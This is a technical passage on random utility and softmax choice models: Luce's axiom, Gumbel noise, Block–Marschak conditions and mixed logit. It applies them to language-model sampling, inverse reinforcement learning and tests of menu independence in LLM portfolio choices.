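- Each option has a fixed utility plus noise, and the noise terms are independent and have one distribution, which is the same on every menu.
- The difference between two noise terms has a distribution function that is continuous and strictly increasing over the whole real line. This excludes noise confined to a finite range, and with it any choice probability of zero or one.
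- As the utilities take all possible values, the model produces every table of choice probabilities that satisfies Luce's axiom, and no others. The tables cover every menu from a set of at least three options.

The noise must then be Gumbel, up to a shift and a change of scale.

Matching Luce's model on pairs does not guarantee that the noise is Gumbel. The match holds if and only if the difference between two noise terms has a logistic distribution, and Gumbel noise with its sign reversed, which has its longer tail on the left, also meets this condition. With utilities of ln 6, ln 2 and 0, reversed noise gives the same pairwise odds as Gumbel noise, which are 3:1, 2:1 and 6:1. On the menu of all three options, however, it gives choice probabilities of 71%, 22% and 8%, while Luce's model gives 67%, 22% and 11%. In 1964 the statistician R. G. Laha constructed another example that is neither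 Gumbel nor reversed Gumbel and has a formula at least a page long.

A single table that satisfies IIA doesn't identify the noise either. Someone who values three options equally picks each one a third of the time under any independent noise, and those choices satisfy Luce's axiom. The theorem concerns the whole range of tables that a kind of noise can produce.

Independence matters just as much, because if the chooser adds the same random amount to all her utilities, the totals become correlated and are no longer Gumbel, but her choices stay the same. The condition that noise is added to a fixed utility also matters, because taking the exponential of every total would change the totals' distributions but not their order. Luce-like choices alone are therefore never evidence that a chooser has Gumbel noise.

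Yellott suspected that choices among three options would be enough to identify any independent noise distribution, up to shift and scale. A year later, *On a functional equation related to Thurstone models* (Yellott, 1978) disproved this with two different noise distributions that give identical choice probabilities on every menu of up to three options. Neither is Gumbel, so the theorem about Luce's model still holds.

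Gumbel noise also has a more intuitive justification. Suppose a guest can have coffee, tea or milk, and the host then puts out k identical cups of each. Her chance of taking coffee should stay the same. Yellott showed that, among independent-noise models that meet the second condition, only Gumbel noise guarantees this for every k and all utilities. The largest of k Gumbel draws is a Gumbel draw shifted up by ln k, and all three drinks get the same shift, so the choice probabilities don't change. With normal noise, the largest of k draws varies less as k grows, so the guest picks the drink with the highest utility more and more often. Debreu's commuter also passes this test, since doubling both the cars and the buses leaves her at half and half, but she breaks IIA when the town doubles only the buses.

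Best and worst choices aren't symmetric, because the Gumbel distribution is skewed. Luce proved in 1959 that if a chooser picks the highest total when asked for the best option and the lowest total when asked for the worst, her best and worst choices can't both follow his axiom with reciprocal weights unless she is indifferent. Yellott avoids this problem by reversing only the fixed utilities and adding fresh Gumbel noise. Sampling software does the equivalent when a user asks a language model for the worst option, because the model computes new scores and the software adds the same kind of noise to them. Whether the new scores are the old ones reversed has to be tested.

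### What every random utility model rules out

Dropping independence allows many models that violate IIA, including nested logit and Tversky's elimination by aspects. The wider class still rules out many choice patterns, including any that violate regularity, the condition that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. A ranking that puts x first among four options also puts x first among any three of them that include x. Adding an option therefore can't increase the share of rankings that put x first, which is the probability of choosing x.

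Block and Marschak found stronger conditions by working out the share of rankings that place an option in each possible position. Take three options, and write p(x, xyz) for the probability of x on the full menu. For x there are four of these Block–Marschak sums:

| Sum | Rankings whose share it gives |
|---|---|
| p(x, xyz) | x first |
| p(x,y) − p(x, xyz) | z, then x, then y |
| p(x,z) − p(x, xyz) | y, then x, then z |
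| 1 − p(x,y) − p(x,z) + p(x, xyz) | x last |

The second row is correct because x beats y in three rankings (x, y, z; x, z, y; and z, x, y), and subtracting the shares of the two with x first leaves the share of the third. Shares can't be negative, so none of the sums can be either. In Im's table from the beginning, y has probability 0.7 against x and 0.8 on the full menu, so the ranking z, y, x would need a share of 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1, which is impossible.

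For any number of options, the general formula starts from a menu D that contains x:

K(x, D) = the sum of (−1)^|E∖D| × p(x, E) over every menu E that contains D

where |E∖D| is the number of options that E adds to D. As Saito proves by inclusion and exclusion, K(x, D) is the share of rankings that put x above the rest of D and below everything outside D. Block and Marschak knew that these sums have to be non-negative. In 1978 the mathematical psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse: if the researcher knows the choice probabilities on every menu and no sum is negative, some distribution over rankings reproduces them all. Salvador Barberá and Prasanta Pattanaik found the same result in economics in 1986, without knowing of his.

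With three options, regularity is enough. The first sum in the table is a probability, and regularity makes the next two non-negative. The last one is equal to

[p(y,x) − p(y, xyz)] + [p(z,x) − p(z, xyz)]

and regularity makes both brackets non-negative. An experimenter with three portfolios who finds no violation of regularity therefore knows that some random utility model fits the choices exactly.

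Choice probabilities over four options can satisfy regularity even when no distribution over rankings can produce them. Suppose each option has probability 1/2 on every menu of two and 1/4 on the full menu {w, x, y, z}. On the menus {x, y, z} and {w, x, y}, x has probability 0.4 and the other two options have 0.3 each. On the remaining menus of three, each option has probability 1/3. Regularity holds because every probability on a menu of three lies between 1/4 and 1/2.

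The rankings in which x beats y make up 50% of the total. In 40% of all rankings x beats both y and z, and in 40% x beats both y and w. Both groups lie inside the same 50%, so they overlap by at least 30%. In the overlap x beats all three, but x is chosen from the full menu only 25% of the time. The corresponding Block–Marschak sum is 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.25 = −0.05. Regularity doesn't rule this out because it compares only two menus at a time, and the contradiction involves four.

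### Testing with some of the menus

Applying Falmagne's theorem requires data on every menu, which is rarely practical with more than a few options. McFadden and Marcel Richter found a condition, the axiom of revealed stochastic preference, that works with any collection of menus. It applies to every list of choices, each consisting of an option and a menu, with repeats allowed. The probabilities of the choices on a list can't add up to more than the largest number of those choices that a single ranking could produce.

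In *Introductory notes on stochastic rationality*, Border (2007) applies the axiom to a cycle. Suppose someone picks x over y, y over z, and z over x, each with probability α. Any ranking agrees with at most two of these choices, so 3α can't exceed 2. The same argument for the opposite cycle gives 3(1 − α) ≤ 2. Some distribution over rankings therefore fits if α is between 1/3 and 2/3, but none fits if α is 3/4. This means random utility allows the majority choices to form a cycle when α is above 1/2, as long as it doesn't exceed 2/3.

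The axiom's necessity has a one-line proof. If the choices come from a mixture of rankings, the total for the list is a weighted average of the totals for the individual rankings, and an average can't exceed the maximum. *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (Stoye, 2019) gives a short geometric proof of the converse. Each ranking corresponds to a table of zeros and ones, and random utility allows exactly the weighted averages of these tables. Those averages form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are the rankings' tables. If a table lies outside the solid, a flat surface separates the two, and that surface corresponds to a list on which the table violates the axiom.

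There are infinitely many lists, but a finite number are enough to define the faces. Finding them often takes too much computation. An experimenter can instead follow Border's suggestion and use linear programming to look for non-negative weights on the rankings that add up to 1 and reproduce the data. There are 120 weights to find with five options and 3.6 million with ten, so the test is much easier when the set of options is small.

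### The same choices from different rankings

With three options, the Block–Marschak sums give the share of each ranking, so the choice probabilities determine the whole distribution over rankings. This no longer holds with four options, because there are 24 rankings, and therefore 23 free shares, but only 17 free choice probabilities.

Consider a town where everyone prefers any wine to any beer. In one version, half the residents rank red wine, white wine, ale, lager, in that order, and the other half rank white, red, lager, ale. In another version, the red-wine drinkers prefer lager and the white-wine drinkers prefer ale. The two versions have no ranking in common, yet each menu gives the same choice shares in both. If the menu includes wine, nobody takes beer, and if it has only the two beers, half the town takes each. The choice shares therefore can't show whether people who prefer red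 wine to white also prefer ale to lager.

To tell the two versions of the town apart, a researcher would have to ask the same resident one question about wine and one about beer, which only works if the resident's ranking stays the same between questions. The difference also affects what the data can predict, because a campaign that persuades red-wine drinkers to give up wine would increase ale sales in one version and lager sales in the other.

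### One chooser, many choosers or an observer in the dark

The randomness in these models can come from three sources. Thurstone attributed it to variation within one person, whose sensations or tastes change from moment to moment. In the wine example, each resident has a fixed ranking, and the randomness comes from picking a resident. McFadden added the researcher's ignorance. A commuter may follow a strict rule, such as taking the bus whenever it rains, and still look random to a researcher who has no record of the weather.

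All three sources of noise can produce the same table of choice probabilities, so the theorems of Falmagne and of McFadden and Richter apply equally to each. Researchers need other evidence to tell the sources apart. A resident with a fixed ranking gives the same answer when asked again, while a person with internal noise may not. The commuter's choices become predictable once the researcher looks up the weather.

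When a language model answers with a single token, the source of the randomness is known. The same prompt gives the same scores, and answers vary because the software samples from the resulting probabilities each time. The model therefore resembles Thurstone's noisy individual, even if it learned its 50–50 split from text by people with firm opinions, half of whom would always give one answer and half the other.

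### Mixing two Luce choosers

A population of Luce choosers usually violates IIA as a group. Suppose half the commuters give the car a weight of 9 and each bus a weight of 1, and the other half give the car 1 and each bus 9. With a car and a red bus available, the first group drives 90% of the time and the second 10%, so commuters overall split evenly between the two. Adding a blue bus lowers the car's share to about 44% and the red bus's to about 28%, whereas IIA requires those two shares to stay equal.

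| | Car | Red bus | Blue bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car lovers | 9/11 = 0.818 | 1/11 = 0.091 | 0.091 |
| Bus lovers | 1/19 = 0.053 | 9/19 = 0.474 | 0.474 |
| Whole town | 0.435 | 0.282 | 0.282 |

The odds of the car against the red bus have risen from 1 to 1.54, a change of 0.43 nats, although they haven't changed within either group. The blue bus draws most of its passengers from people who would otherwise take the red one. Regularity still holds, since the shares of the car and the red bus have both fallen. The town's choices also fit a random utility model, because each group's choices come from a mixture of rankings, and combining two such mixtures gives another. With more extreme weights, the shares approach Debreu's 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus.

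Mixed logit extends this to any number of types. Let β stand for a person's tastes, such as the weights she puts on risk and return. For each β the choice probabilities follow a softmax, and the model averages them over the distribution of β in the population:

p(x, A) = the average over β of exp(u(x, β)) / (the sum of exp(u(y, β)) over every y in A)

Mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as we like. A type with very large gaps between its utilities almost always follows a single ranking, so a suitable mixture of types can approximate any mixture of rankings. The drawback is that a researcher who can choose any distribution of tastes can fit any table that the Block–Marschak sums allow. In practice researchers assume a particular distribution, such as a normal one, and the results depend on that choice.

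We have to average after applying the softmax. If we average the two groups' utilities first, the car and both buses get the same utility, and the softmax gives each of them one third. A language model that accurately imitates a mixed population can therefore violate IIA. To reproduce the town's shares, its scores for the car and the red bus would have to be equal in the two-option prompt and 0.43 nats apart in the three-option prompt.

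### Logit scores as utilities

The noise in Buchanan and Foster's theorem about softmax sampling is Gumbel noise. At temperature T, sampling is equivalent to taking the token with the highest value of

(logit score) + T × (independent Gumbel noise)

Within one prompt, this equivalence is exact for any scores and any positive temperature, over the entire vocabulary. It holds only if the software doesn't truncate the distribution, because Gumbel noise gives every token some chance of winning, and truncation removes that chance for the tokens it cuts. Buchanan and Foster therefore set top-p to 1 in their experiments.

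Economists have to assume a distribution for the noise before they can estimate utilities from choices. A researcher with an open-weight model can read the scores and measure the gap between two of them without first answering Yellott's question of which noise distribution produces the choices.

In practice, most software picks a token using one random number between 0 and 1, which doesn't behave like a random ranking. Suppose a, b and c have weights 6, 2 and 1, and the random number is 0.7. With only a and b on the menu, a covers the range from 0 to 0.75, so the software picks a. When c is added, a covers only the range up to 0.667, so the software picks b with the same number. No fixed ranking could produce a switch from a to b because c was added. If the software instead used Gumbel noise and kept the same noise when c was added, the choice could only stay at a or move to c. Under both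 methods, the probability of choosing a is 75% on the smaller menu and 67% on the larger one.

To get from scores to preferences, Buchanan and Foster add an assumption. They write the score of option i in prompt x as

uᵢ(x) = κVᵢ(x) + ζ(x)

where V is the utility, κ is a positive constant that converts utility into nats, and ζ(x) is an amount that all options in the prompt share, so it cancels. As it stands, the equation excludes nothing, because V may depend on the prompt and we could simply call the scores themselves V. It becomes a real claim when V depends only on the portfolio and κ stays the same across prompts. In their application,

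V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion.

Their sample prompt offers a choice between a portfolio with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and one with a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. For Llama 3.1 70B, they estimate β at 0.005 and κ at 0.162, which gives the two portfolios utilities of about 4.4 and 9.3. The gap of 4.9 corresponds to 0.79 nats, so the formula gives the riskier portfolio a probability of 69%. For Gemma 4, with a β of 0.004 and a κ of 1.482, the utility gap is only slightly larger, at 5.3, but it corresponds to 7.9 nats, which makes the riskier portfolio a near-certain choice. Most of the difference between the two models comes from κ, which measures how strongly the scores respond to utility.

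In the seven open-weight models, the formula explains between 89% and 98% of the variation in score gaps over 680 pairs of portfolios, after correction for the effect of the labels. This is good evidence that something close to a fixed utility accounts for the choices across pairs, which the softmax alone could not guarantee. But every prompt in this estimation has exactly two options, so the fit can't show that the utilities stay the same when the number of options changes. When Buchanan and Foster added a third, inferior portfolio in a separate test, the odds between the first two shifted in every model.

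They describe IIA as an implication of "the random utility model", which is true of the version with fixed utilities and independent Gumbel noise but not of the wider class, as the two groups of commuters show. For single-token answers, the failure of IIA means that the score gaps changed with the prompt, because the software draws its noise from the same distribution every time. The logit scores therefore can't be utilities that stay fixed for each portfolio across menus. The choice probabilities may still fit some other distribution over rankings, which only a violation of regularity or a negative Block–Marschak sum would rule out.

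When a model reasons before it answers, the text of its reasoning adds another source of randomness. If each run drew a ranking from a fixed distribution, the final answers would follow a random utility model, even if the last token were nearly certain given the reasoning. But the model writes its reasoning after reading the menu, so adding a third portfolio can change which considerations come up and how often. The sampling procedure doesn't prevent this change from making one of the original portfolios more likely to be chosen.

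## Boltzmann-rational agents and inferring reward from behaviour

A driver crossing a city makes dozens of choices in a row, and the value of each turn depends on where it leads. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what the driver wants, expressed as a reward function, from the whole sequence of turns and a model of where each one leads. A navigation program can then use this reward function to plan trips between places that no recorded driver visited, which a program that only copies recorded turns could not do.

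Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* in 2000. Economists had been working on nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice (Rawat and Rust, 2026). *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* is Rawat and Rust's survey of both fields. In the largest application they know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

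Ng and Russell assumed that the person acts optimally. But real drivers miss turns, and under this assumption a single missed turn would rule out the true reward. Much of the later work assumes instead that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning they choose an action or a whole path with probability proportional to the exponential of the product of its value and a rationality parameter. This is the softmax with the rationality parameter in place of 1/T.

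### Choosing actions or whole paths

In the standard setting, an agent in state s takes an action a, collects a reward and moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness. Q*(s, a) is the total reward it can expect if it takes a now and acts optimally ever after, usually with later rewards discounted. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed in 2007 that the agent chooses a with probability

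p(a | s) = exp(α Q*(s, a)) / (the sum of exp(α Q*(s, b)) over every action b)

where α measures the observer's confidence that the agent picks good actions.

An observer can use the formula to treat each action as evidence about the reward. Suppose a driver wants either speed or scenery, the road the driver prefers has a reward 1 higher than the other in both cases, and α = 1. A driver who wants scenery takes the scenic road 73% of the time, and one who wants speed takes it 27% of the time. If the observer starts with even odds and sees the driver take the scenic road three times, the observer should be 95% sure that the driver wants scenery.

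Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the softmax to complete paths:

p(path) = exp(reward of the path) / (the sum of exp(reward) over all paths)

The two models can predict opposite turns for the same driver. Suppose a left turn leads to one path worth 1, and a right turn leads to ten paths worth 0 each. With a rationality parameter of 1, the path model gives the left turn a probability of e/(e + 10), or 21%, so the driver takes the worse side 79% of the time. The action model compares only the best path on each side and gives the left turn e/(e + 1), or 73%. If the driver turns right, an observer using the action model would count that as evidence against the left path, while an observer using the path model would have expected it.

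The path model also implies a softmax at each junction, but with a different value for each turn. The exponentials for the paths on the right sum to 10, so the right turn has a value of ln 10, or about 2.30, compared with 1 for the left. Whether having ten poor paths should raise a turn's value depends on what the noise represents. Rawat and Rust show that the same formulas follow if the driver's utilities receive new Gumbel shocks during the trip. A driver who will hear traffic news on the way benefits from having ten roads to choose from, but having ten worthless roads instead of one doesn't help if the noise represents lapses of attention.

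Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good paths, two of which share their first stretch of road. The path model gives each path a third, while the action model gives 50% to the separate path and 25% to each of the others. They count this against the action model, because equally good paths get unequal probabilities and the shares can change on the return trip, where the roads branch at different points. But the same split appears in Debreu's example of a car and two buses. If the two overlapping paths differ only in their last hundred metres, the action model gives the more sensible answer.

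Ziebart and colleagues compared the models on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. On 7,403 held-out trips, the most likely route under the path model overlapped with the real one for 78.8% of the distance on average, compared with 77.3% under the action model. The advantage is small, and it was measured on a road network where most alternatives are distinct routes.

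### The softmax as a trade-off between utility and entropy

The softmax also describes a chooser with a fixed utility and no random shocks, who picks the probabilities themselves. Suppose she maximizes

(the sum of p(x) u(x)) + T × H(p), where H(p) = −(the sum of p(x) ln p(x))

H is the entropy of her choice. It is zero if she always takes the same option, and it reaches its maximum, ln n, if she spreads her choices evenly over n options. At the best probabilities, moving a little probability from one option to another gains nothing, so the derivative has to be the same number m for every option:

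u(x) − T ln p(x) − T = m

Solving for p(x) gives exp(u(x)/T) times a constant. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, this is the softmax at temperature T. Suppose two options have utilities 1 and 0, and T = 1. Always choosing the better one scores 1, and a coin flip scores 0.5 + 0.69 = 1.19. The softmax split of 73 to 27 scores 0.73 + 0.58 = 1.31, the highest possible score.

In *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015) offer several reasons why someone might value entropy. She may be unsure of her own utility and randomize as a hedge, which would fit Agranov and Ortoleva's finding that some subjects paid for a coin flip. Or choosing precisely may take effort, so she accepts some errors to avoid it. Both explanations give the same choice probabilities.

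They also replace entropy with a general cost that depends only on the probability of each option. Entropy is the case that gives IIA, but the whole class has a testable implication: if x is at least as likely as y on one menu, the same must hold on every menu that contains both. Debreu's commuter violates this condition, because she is equally likely to choose the car and the red bus when they are the only options, but more likely to choose the car than the red bus when there is also a blue bus. Her choices fit a random utility model but no model in this class. A language model would also violate the condition if it favoured portfolio A over B in one prompt, then B over A after the experimenter added a third portfolio.

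### Utility plus bias

With entropy in the objective, the chooser pays for departing from an even split. She might instead pay for departing from a habit. If q(x) is how often she would take x out of habit, and she maximizes

(the sum of p(x) u(x)) − T × (the sum of p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)])

then the same derivation gives probabilities proportional to q(x) exp(u(x)/T), which is

p(x) ∝ exp(u(x)/T + b(x)), with b(x) = ln q(x)

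The term b is a bias, so an option can now be chosen often because it is good or because it is usual. Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning have often used this penalty, with the model before training as the habit. If the training reached its optimum, an output could have a high probability because of its reward or because of the text that the earlier model had learned to imitate.

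Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, derive such a bias from the cost of information. Their chooser doesn't know the payoffs, but she can learn about them at a price λ per unit of information. If she decides optimally what to learn, she picks option i with probability proportional to

exp((vᵢ + αᵢ)/λ)

where vᵢ is the true payoff and αᵢ reflects what she believed beforehand. The ratio αᵢ/λ equals the logarithm of how often she picks i overall, averaged over all the situations she might face. When information becomes more expensive, she relies more on these prior beliefs and less on the payoffs.

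This chooser ignores duplicates, so if she knows in advance that the red and blue buses are equally good, adding a second bus doesn't change how often she drives.

Adding an option can also make an existing one more likely to be chosen, which no random utility model allows. A commuter might find driving slightly better than the bus in rain and clearly worse in dry weather. Checking the forecast isn't worth the trouble, so she always takes the bus. Then she gets a bicycle, which is much better than the bus on dry days but much worse on wet ones. Now she checks the forecast, cycles when it is dry and drives when it rains, although she never drove before. The formula for her choice probabilities still has the form of a softmax, but its bias terms change when the set of options changes.

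In the model of Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2022), in *Multinomial Logit Processes and Preference Discovery*, the bias stays fixed and the noise depends on the time t available for the decision:

p(a, A) ∝ exp(u(a)/λ(t) + α(a))

Here the bias α isn't divided by the noise. For a shopper choosing snacks, the bias covers what she takes in at a glance, such as brand and price, while the utility also covers what she has to read on the label. IIA holds at every deadline because neither term depends on the menu.

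The same authors propose a process that could produce these probabilities. In the version without bias, the chooser compares a random pair of options, keeps the winner, and goes on comparing the current winner with another option until time runs out. They simulated 10,000 choosers with four seconds to pick one of eight snacks, using settings based on laboratory data. The choosers made 18 comparisons on average, and their choices were almost indistinguishable from a softmax.

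### Separating utility from habit

A single set of choices can't separate u from α, because only their sum affects the probabilities. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues separate them by comparing choices made with time to think and choices made without any. With no time, λ is infinite and only the bias remains. The change in log-odds after deliberation is therefore due to utility alone:

(log-odds of a over b at time t) − (log-odds at time 0) = [u(a) − u(b)]/λ(t)

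Suppose a shopper chooses a familiar brand over a new one 80% of the time when she has no time to think, and 60% of the time when she has ten seconds. The log-odds in favour of the familiar brand fall from 1.39 to 0.41 nats. Deliberation has moved her 0.98 nats toward the new brand, so according to this method she prefers it, even though she still usually buys the familiar one.

Data can refute the model, which implies that if deliberation moves one pair twice as far as another after ten seconds, it also does so after twenty. The interpretation also assumes that thinking helps, but the paper cites evidence that generous deadlines can lead to distraction and fatigue, and so to worse choices.

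Changing a language model's sampling temperature can't reproduce the effect of changing λ. The software divides the whole logit by T, so if the logit contains a utility part and a habit part, both scale by the same factor. After ten seconds, the shopper has 0.98 nats of utility for the new brand and 1.39 nats of bias for the familiar one. If further deliberation halves λ, the utility part doubles to 1.96, the bias stays at 1.39, and the shopper chooses the new brand 64% of the time. If software halves the sampling temperature instead, both parts double and the familiar brand's share rises from 60% to 69%. Even a temperature near zero may therefore favour the most habitual option.

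An experimenter needs an intervention that changes the weight of utility without changing the bias. With a language model, she could compare answers given immediately with answers given after reasoning of various lengths, or compare the model before and after reinforcement learning. Neither comparison is sure to isolate the weight of utility. Reasoning adds text to the prompt, which may also change the bias, and training may stop far from the optimum the formula describes.

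### Paths that are nearly the same

In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) argue that the red bus/blue bus problem is more severe for robot movements than for commuters' choices. A robot arm can move a mug across a table along infinitely many paths, most of which closely resemble others. Suppose two equally good paths lead around an obstacle, one on each side. Adding two near-copies of the right path cuts the left path's probability under the Boltzmann model from a half to a quarter.

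Their repair divides the weight of each path by the number of paths like it:

p(path) ∝ exp(reward of the path) / (total similarity of the path to all the paths)

Similarity depends on measurable features such as length or distance from the obstacle. In the earlier example, if the ten paths worth 0 are nearly identical, the weight of each of those paths falls by a factor of ten. The driver then takes the better side 73% of the time, as in the action model.

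Bobu and colleagues tested the idea on people in a browser task, with different participants for each version. When each side had one good path, 47.5% went left, compared with 41% when there was one on the left and three on the right. For the second version, the ordinary path model predicted 23% and the repaired model 47.5%. The observed 41% is inconsistent with the ordinary model's prediction and compatible with the repaired model's, but only 37 people saw that version, so the result is also compatible with a modest duplicate effect.

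Crowding also distorts what a robot learns. The ordinary path model gives a demonstration with many good neighbours a low probability even under the correct reward, so the robot learns too little from it and too much from a demonstration with few neighbours. In simulations, whichever of the two models generated the choices, inference worked best when the observer used the same one. When twelve people guided a real robot arm, the repaired model gave steadier estimates from single demonstrations in two of three tasks, as long as the robot compared each demonstration with at most a hundred alternative paths. The ordinary model gave steadier estimates when the researchers pooled all twelve demonstrations.

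The repair depends on which features the robot measures. If it measures only length, it will treat equally long paths on the left and right as duplicates, even if people see them as different.

### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Even if the Boltzmann model is right, behaviour doesn't fully determine the reward because, as with any softmax, the observer can't separate the scale of the reward from the rationality parameter. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) shows that the same problem arises in games with several agents, where a wrong guess about the rationality parameter biases the scale of every estimated reward.

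The ratio between two reward weights can be inferred from behaviour even when the temperature is unknown. If each extra minute lowers a route's score by 0.1 nats and each extra dollar lowers it by 0.5 nats, a minute is worth 20 cents at any temperature. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on routes and daily activities, adds the condition that nothing left out of the model distorts the two estimates.

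Choices over time bring a further ambiguity. Imagine that a city pays drivers $5 whenever they enter the old town and charges them $5 whenever they leave it. Every route to a given destination gains or loses the same amount, so nobody has a reason to drive differently. In general, an observer can pick any function Φ of the state and change the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the expected value of Φ in the next state) − Φ(s)

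where γ is the discount factor, and the behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational agent that takes these future values into account stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the theorem that, with the discount factor and the effects of actions known, this is all that behaviour leaves open. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general settings, where rewards in situations the agent never reaches also remain free.

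The ambiguity matters when the environment changes. An observer might credit the $5 to a particular left turn because that turn leads into the old town. If the city later rebuilds the junction, the payments no longer cancel, and the observer will predict the wrong routes. Watching the same person in several environments can remove much of this ambiguity, because a false reward that cancels in one usually won't cancel in the others.

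### Splitting reward from planner

More environments don't help if the observer is also unsure how the person turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the rule that does this a planner. They describe a person as a pair, one planner and one reward function, and point out that for any behaviour and any reward whatsoever, some planner connects the two. Three extreme pairs fit everyone:

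| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| 1 for whatever the person in fact does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for whatever the person in fact does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| 0 for everything | Ignores the reward and follows a fixed list of actions |

Scientists normally choose between such alternatives by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and find that preferring simplicity makes the problem worse. All three extreme pairs are about as short as any pair that fits, because a program can build each of them from the behaviour in a few lines. Human biases take a lot of detail to describe, so a realistic pair is probably longer. Any realistic pair also has an opposite of nearly the same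 length, in which the person wants the reverse of everything and plans to get as little of it as possible.

The argument about length is open to dispute. Program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann grant that their theorem fails in a language contrived to make the realistic pair short. They also offer only qualitative arguments that realistic pairs are long, and call the claim a conjecture. The argument from opposites is harder to dispute, because adding two minus signs to a program barely lengthens it in any ordinary language.

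One could also object that people infer each other's wants all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational that didn't come from observation alone. They see "no reason for despair", since a few such assumptions, together with enough data, might determine the rest.

The Boltzmann model is one of these assumptions. It requires a positive rationality parameter, which rules out people who aim for the opposite of what they want. The deliberation method of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues relies on another assumption, that people choose better when they have time to think. Both are plausible for people, but an observer couldn't confirm or refute them by collecting more choices.

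### When the assumed rationality is wrong

The Boltzmann model treats mistakes as independent random errors, but people often make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose someone wants to save money but gives in to the temptation to spend it every day. An observer starts with even odds on whether her reward for saving is 1 unit higher or 1 unit lower than her reward for spending. With a rationality parameter of 1, each purchase multiplies the odds that she prefers spending by e. After ten purchases, those odds are about 22,000 to 1, and the observer is nearly certain, wrongly, that she prefers spending.

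*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the standard models of behaviour as wrong in most applications. Researchers have tried to improve them by adding particular biases by hand or by learning the planner from data.

More recent results suggest that the kind of error matters. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an expert whose randomness differs from what the learner assumed is equivalent to an expert with a rescaled reward. If the difference is small enough, the learned reward transfers to new environments about as well as the expert's own behaviour does. This covers errors in the amount of noise and slight mistakes about the goal, but it wouldn't help the observer of the reluctant spender, whose behaviour suggests a quite different reward.

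*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers how to infer the preferences of a person who is still learning what works. It is not enough to assume that she does nearly as well as the best policy in the long run, because she may reveal nothing about how she ranks the options she avoids. Assuming that she is Boltzmann-rational gives guarantees about what can be inferred, because even her rare choices then carry information. But a perfectly Boltzmann-rational agent has to know the exact value of every action, which a learner by definition doesn't.

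### Every positive policy is Boltzmann-rational for some reward

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Logarithms again supply scores that fit any positive probabilities, so let the reward for each token be

r(text, token) = ln p(token | text)

These rewards add up to the logarithm of the whole reply's probability, so the model samples replies with exactly the probabilities that the path model gives at a rationality of 1. The same is true of a network with random weights that outputs gibberish.

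The construction works for any policy that gives every action a positive probability. Rawat and Rust describe the general version, in which the log-odds between two actions equal the difference between their values. An observer who knows the policy can therefore infer a reward that produces it.

Changing the sampling temperature doesn't test the claim either, although it isn't simply a change in rationality. Suppose a model replies with just "Yes" half the time, and otherwise with "No" followed by one of ten equally likely explanations. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares and rescales the probabilities at each token, so "Yes" stays at 50%. If the temperature applied to whole replies, as it does in the path model, the weights would be 0.25 for "Yes" and 0.0025 for each of the ten others, and "Yes" would rise to 91%. Replies sampled token by token at the lower temperature are still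 Boltzmann-rational, but for a reward that isn't a multiple of the old one.

A reward function becomes informative when the researcher limits what it can depend on. Ziebart and colleagues described more than 300,000 road segments with 22 features, such as road type, speed and turns, and used the same weights for every destination, so the weights could have failed to predict new trips. Buchanan and Foster's portfolio formula could have failed in the same way, because it lets utility depend only on return and risk.

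## Tests of menu independence in language models

In Buchanan and Foster's formula, a portfolio's utility depends only on its return and risk. If the formula is right, adding a third portfolio to the prompt should not change the difference in utility between the first two. To test this, an experimenter measures the log-odds of choosing a over b in a prompt that lists only those two options, then adds an option c and measures them again. Under IIA, the two measurements must be equal.

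The experimenter averages the log-odds over every order of the options (two for a pair, six for a menu of three) to cancel label and position effects.

Suppose a and b start at 0.50 each. The table shows three possible results of adding c.

| a, b, c | Shift toward a | IIA | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0 | holds | holds |
| 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.41 nats | fails | holds |
| 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.88 nats | fails | fails |

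In the second row, adding c lowers the probability of b by four times as much as it lowers the probability of a. A mixture of rankings can produce this if most of the rankings that put c first put b second. In the third row, the probability of a rises when another option is added, which is impossible in any random utility model with the same distribution on both menus.

The two conditions almost coincide when c is rarely chosen. If c has a probability of 1%, a and b share the other 99%. If a and b start at even odds, a shift of about 0.02 nats in their log odds raises one of them above 50%.

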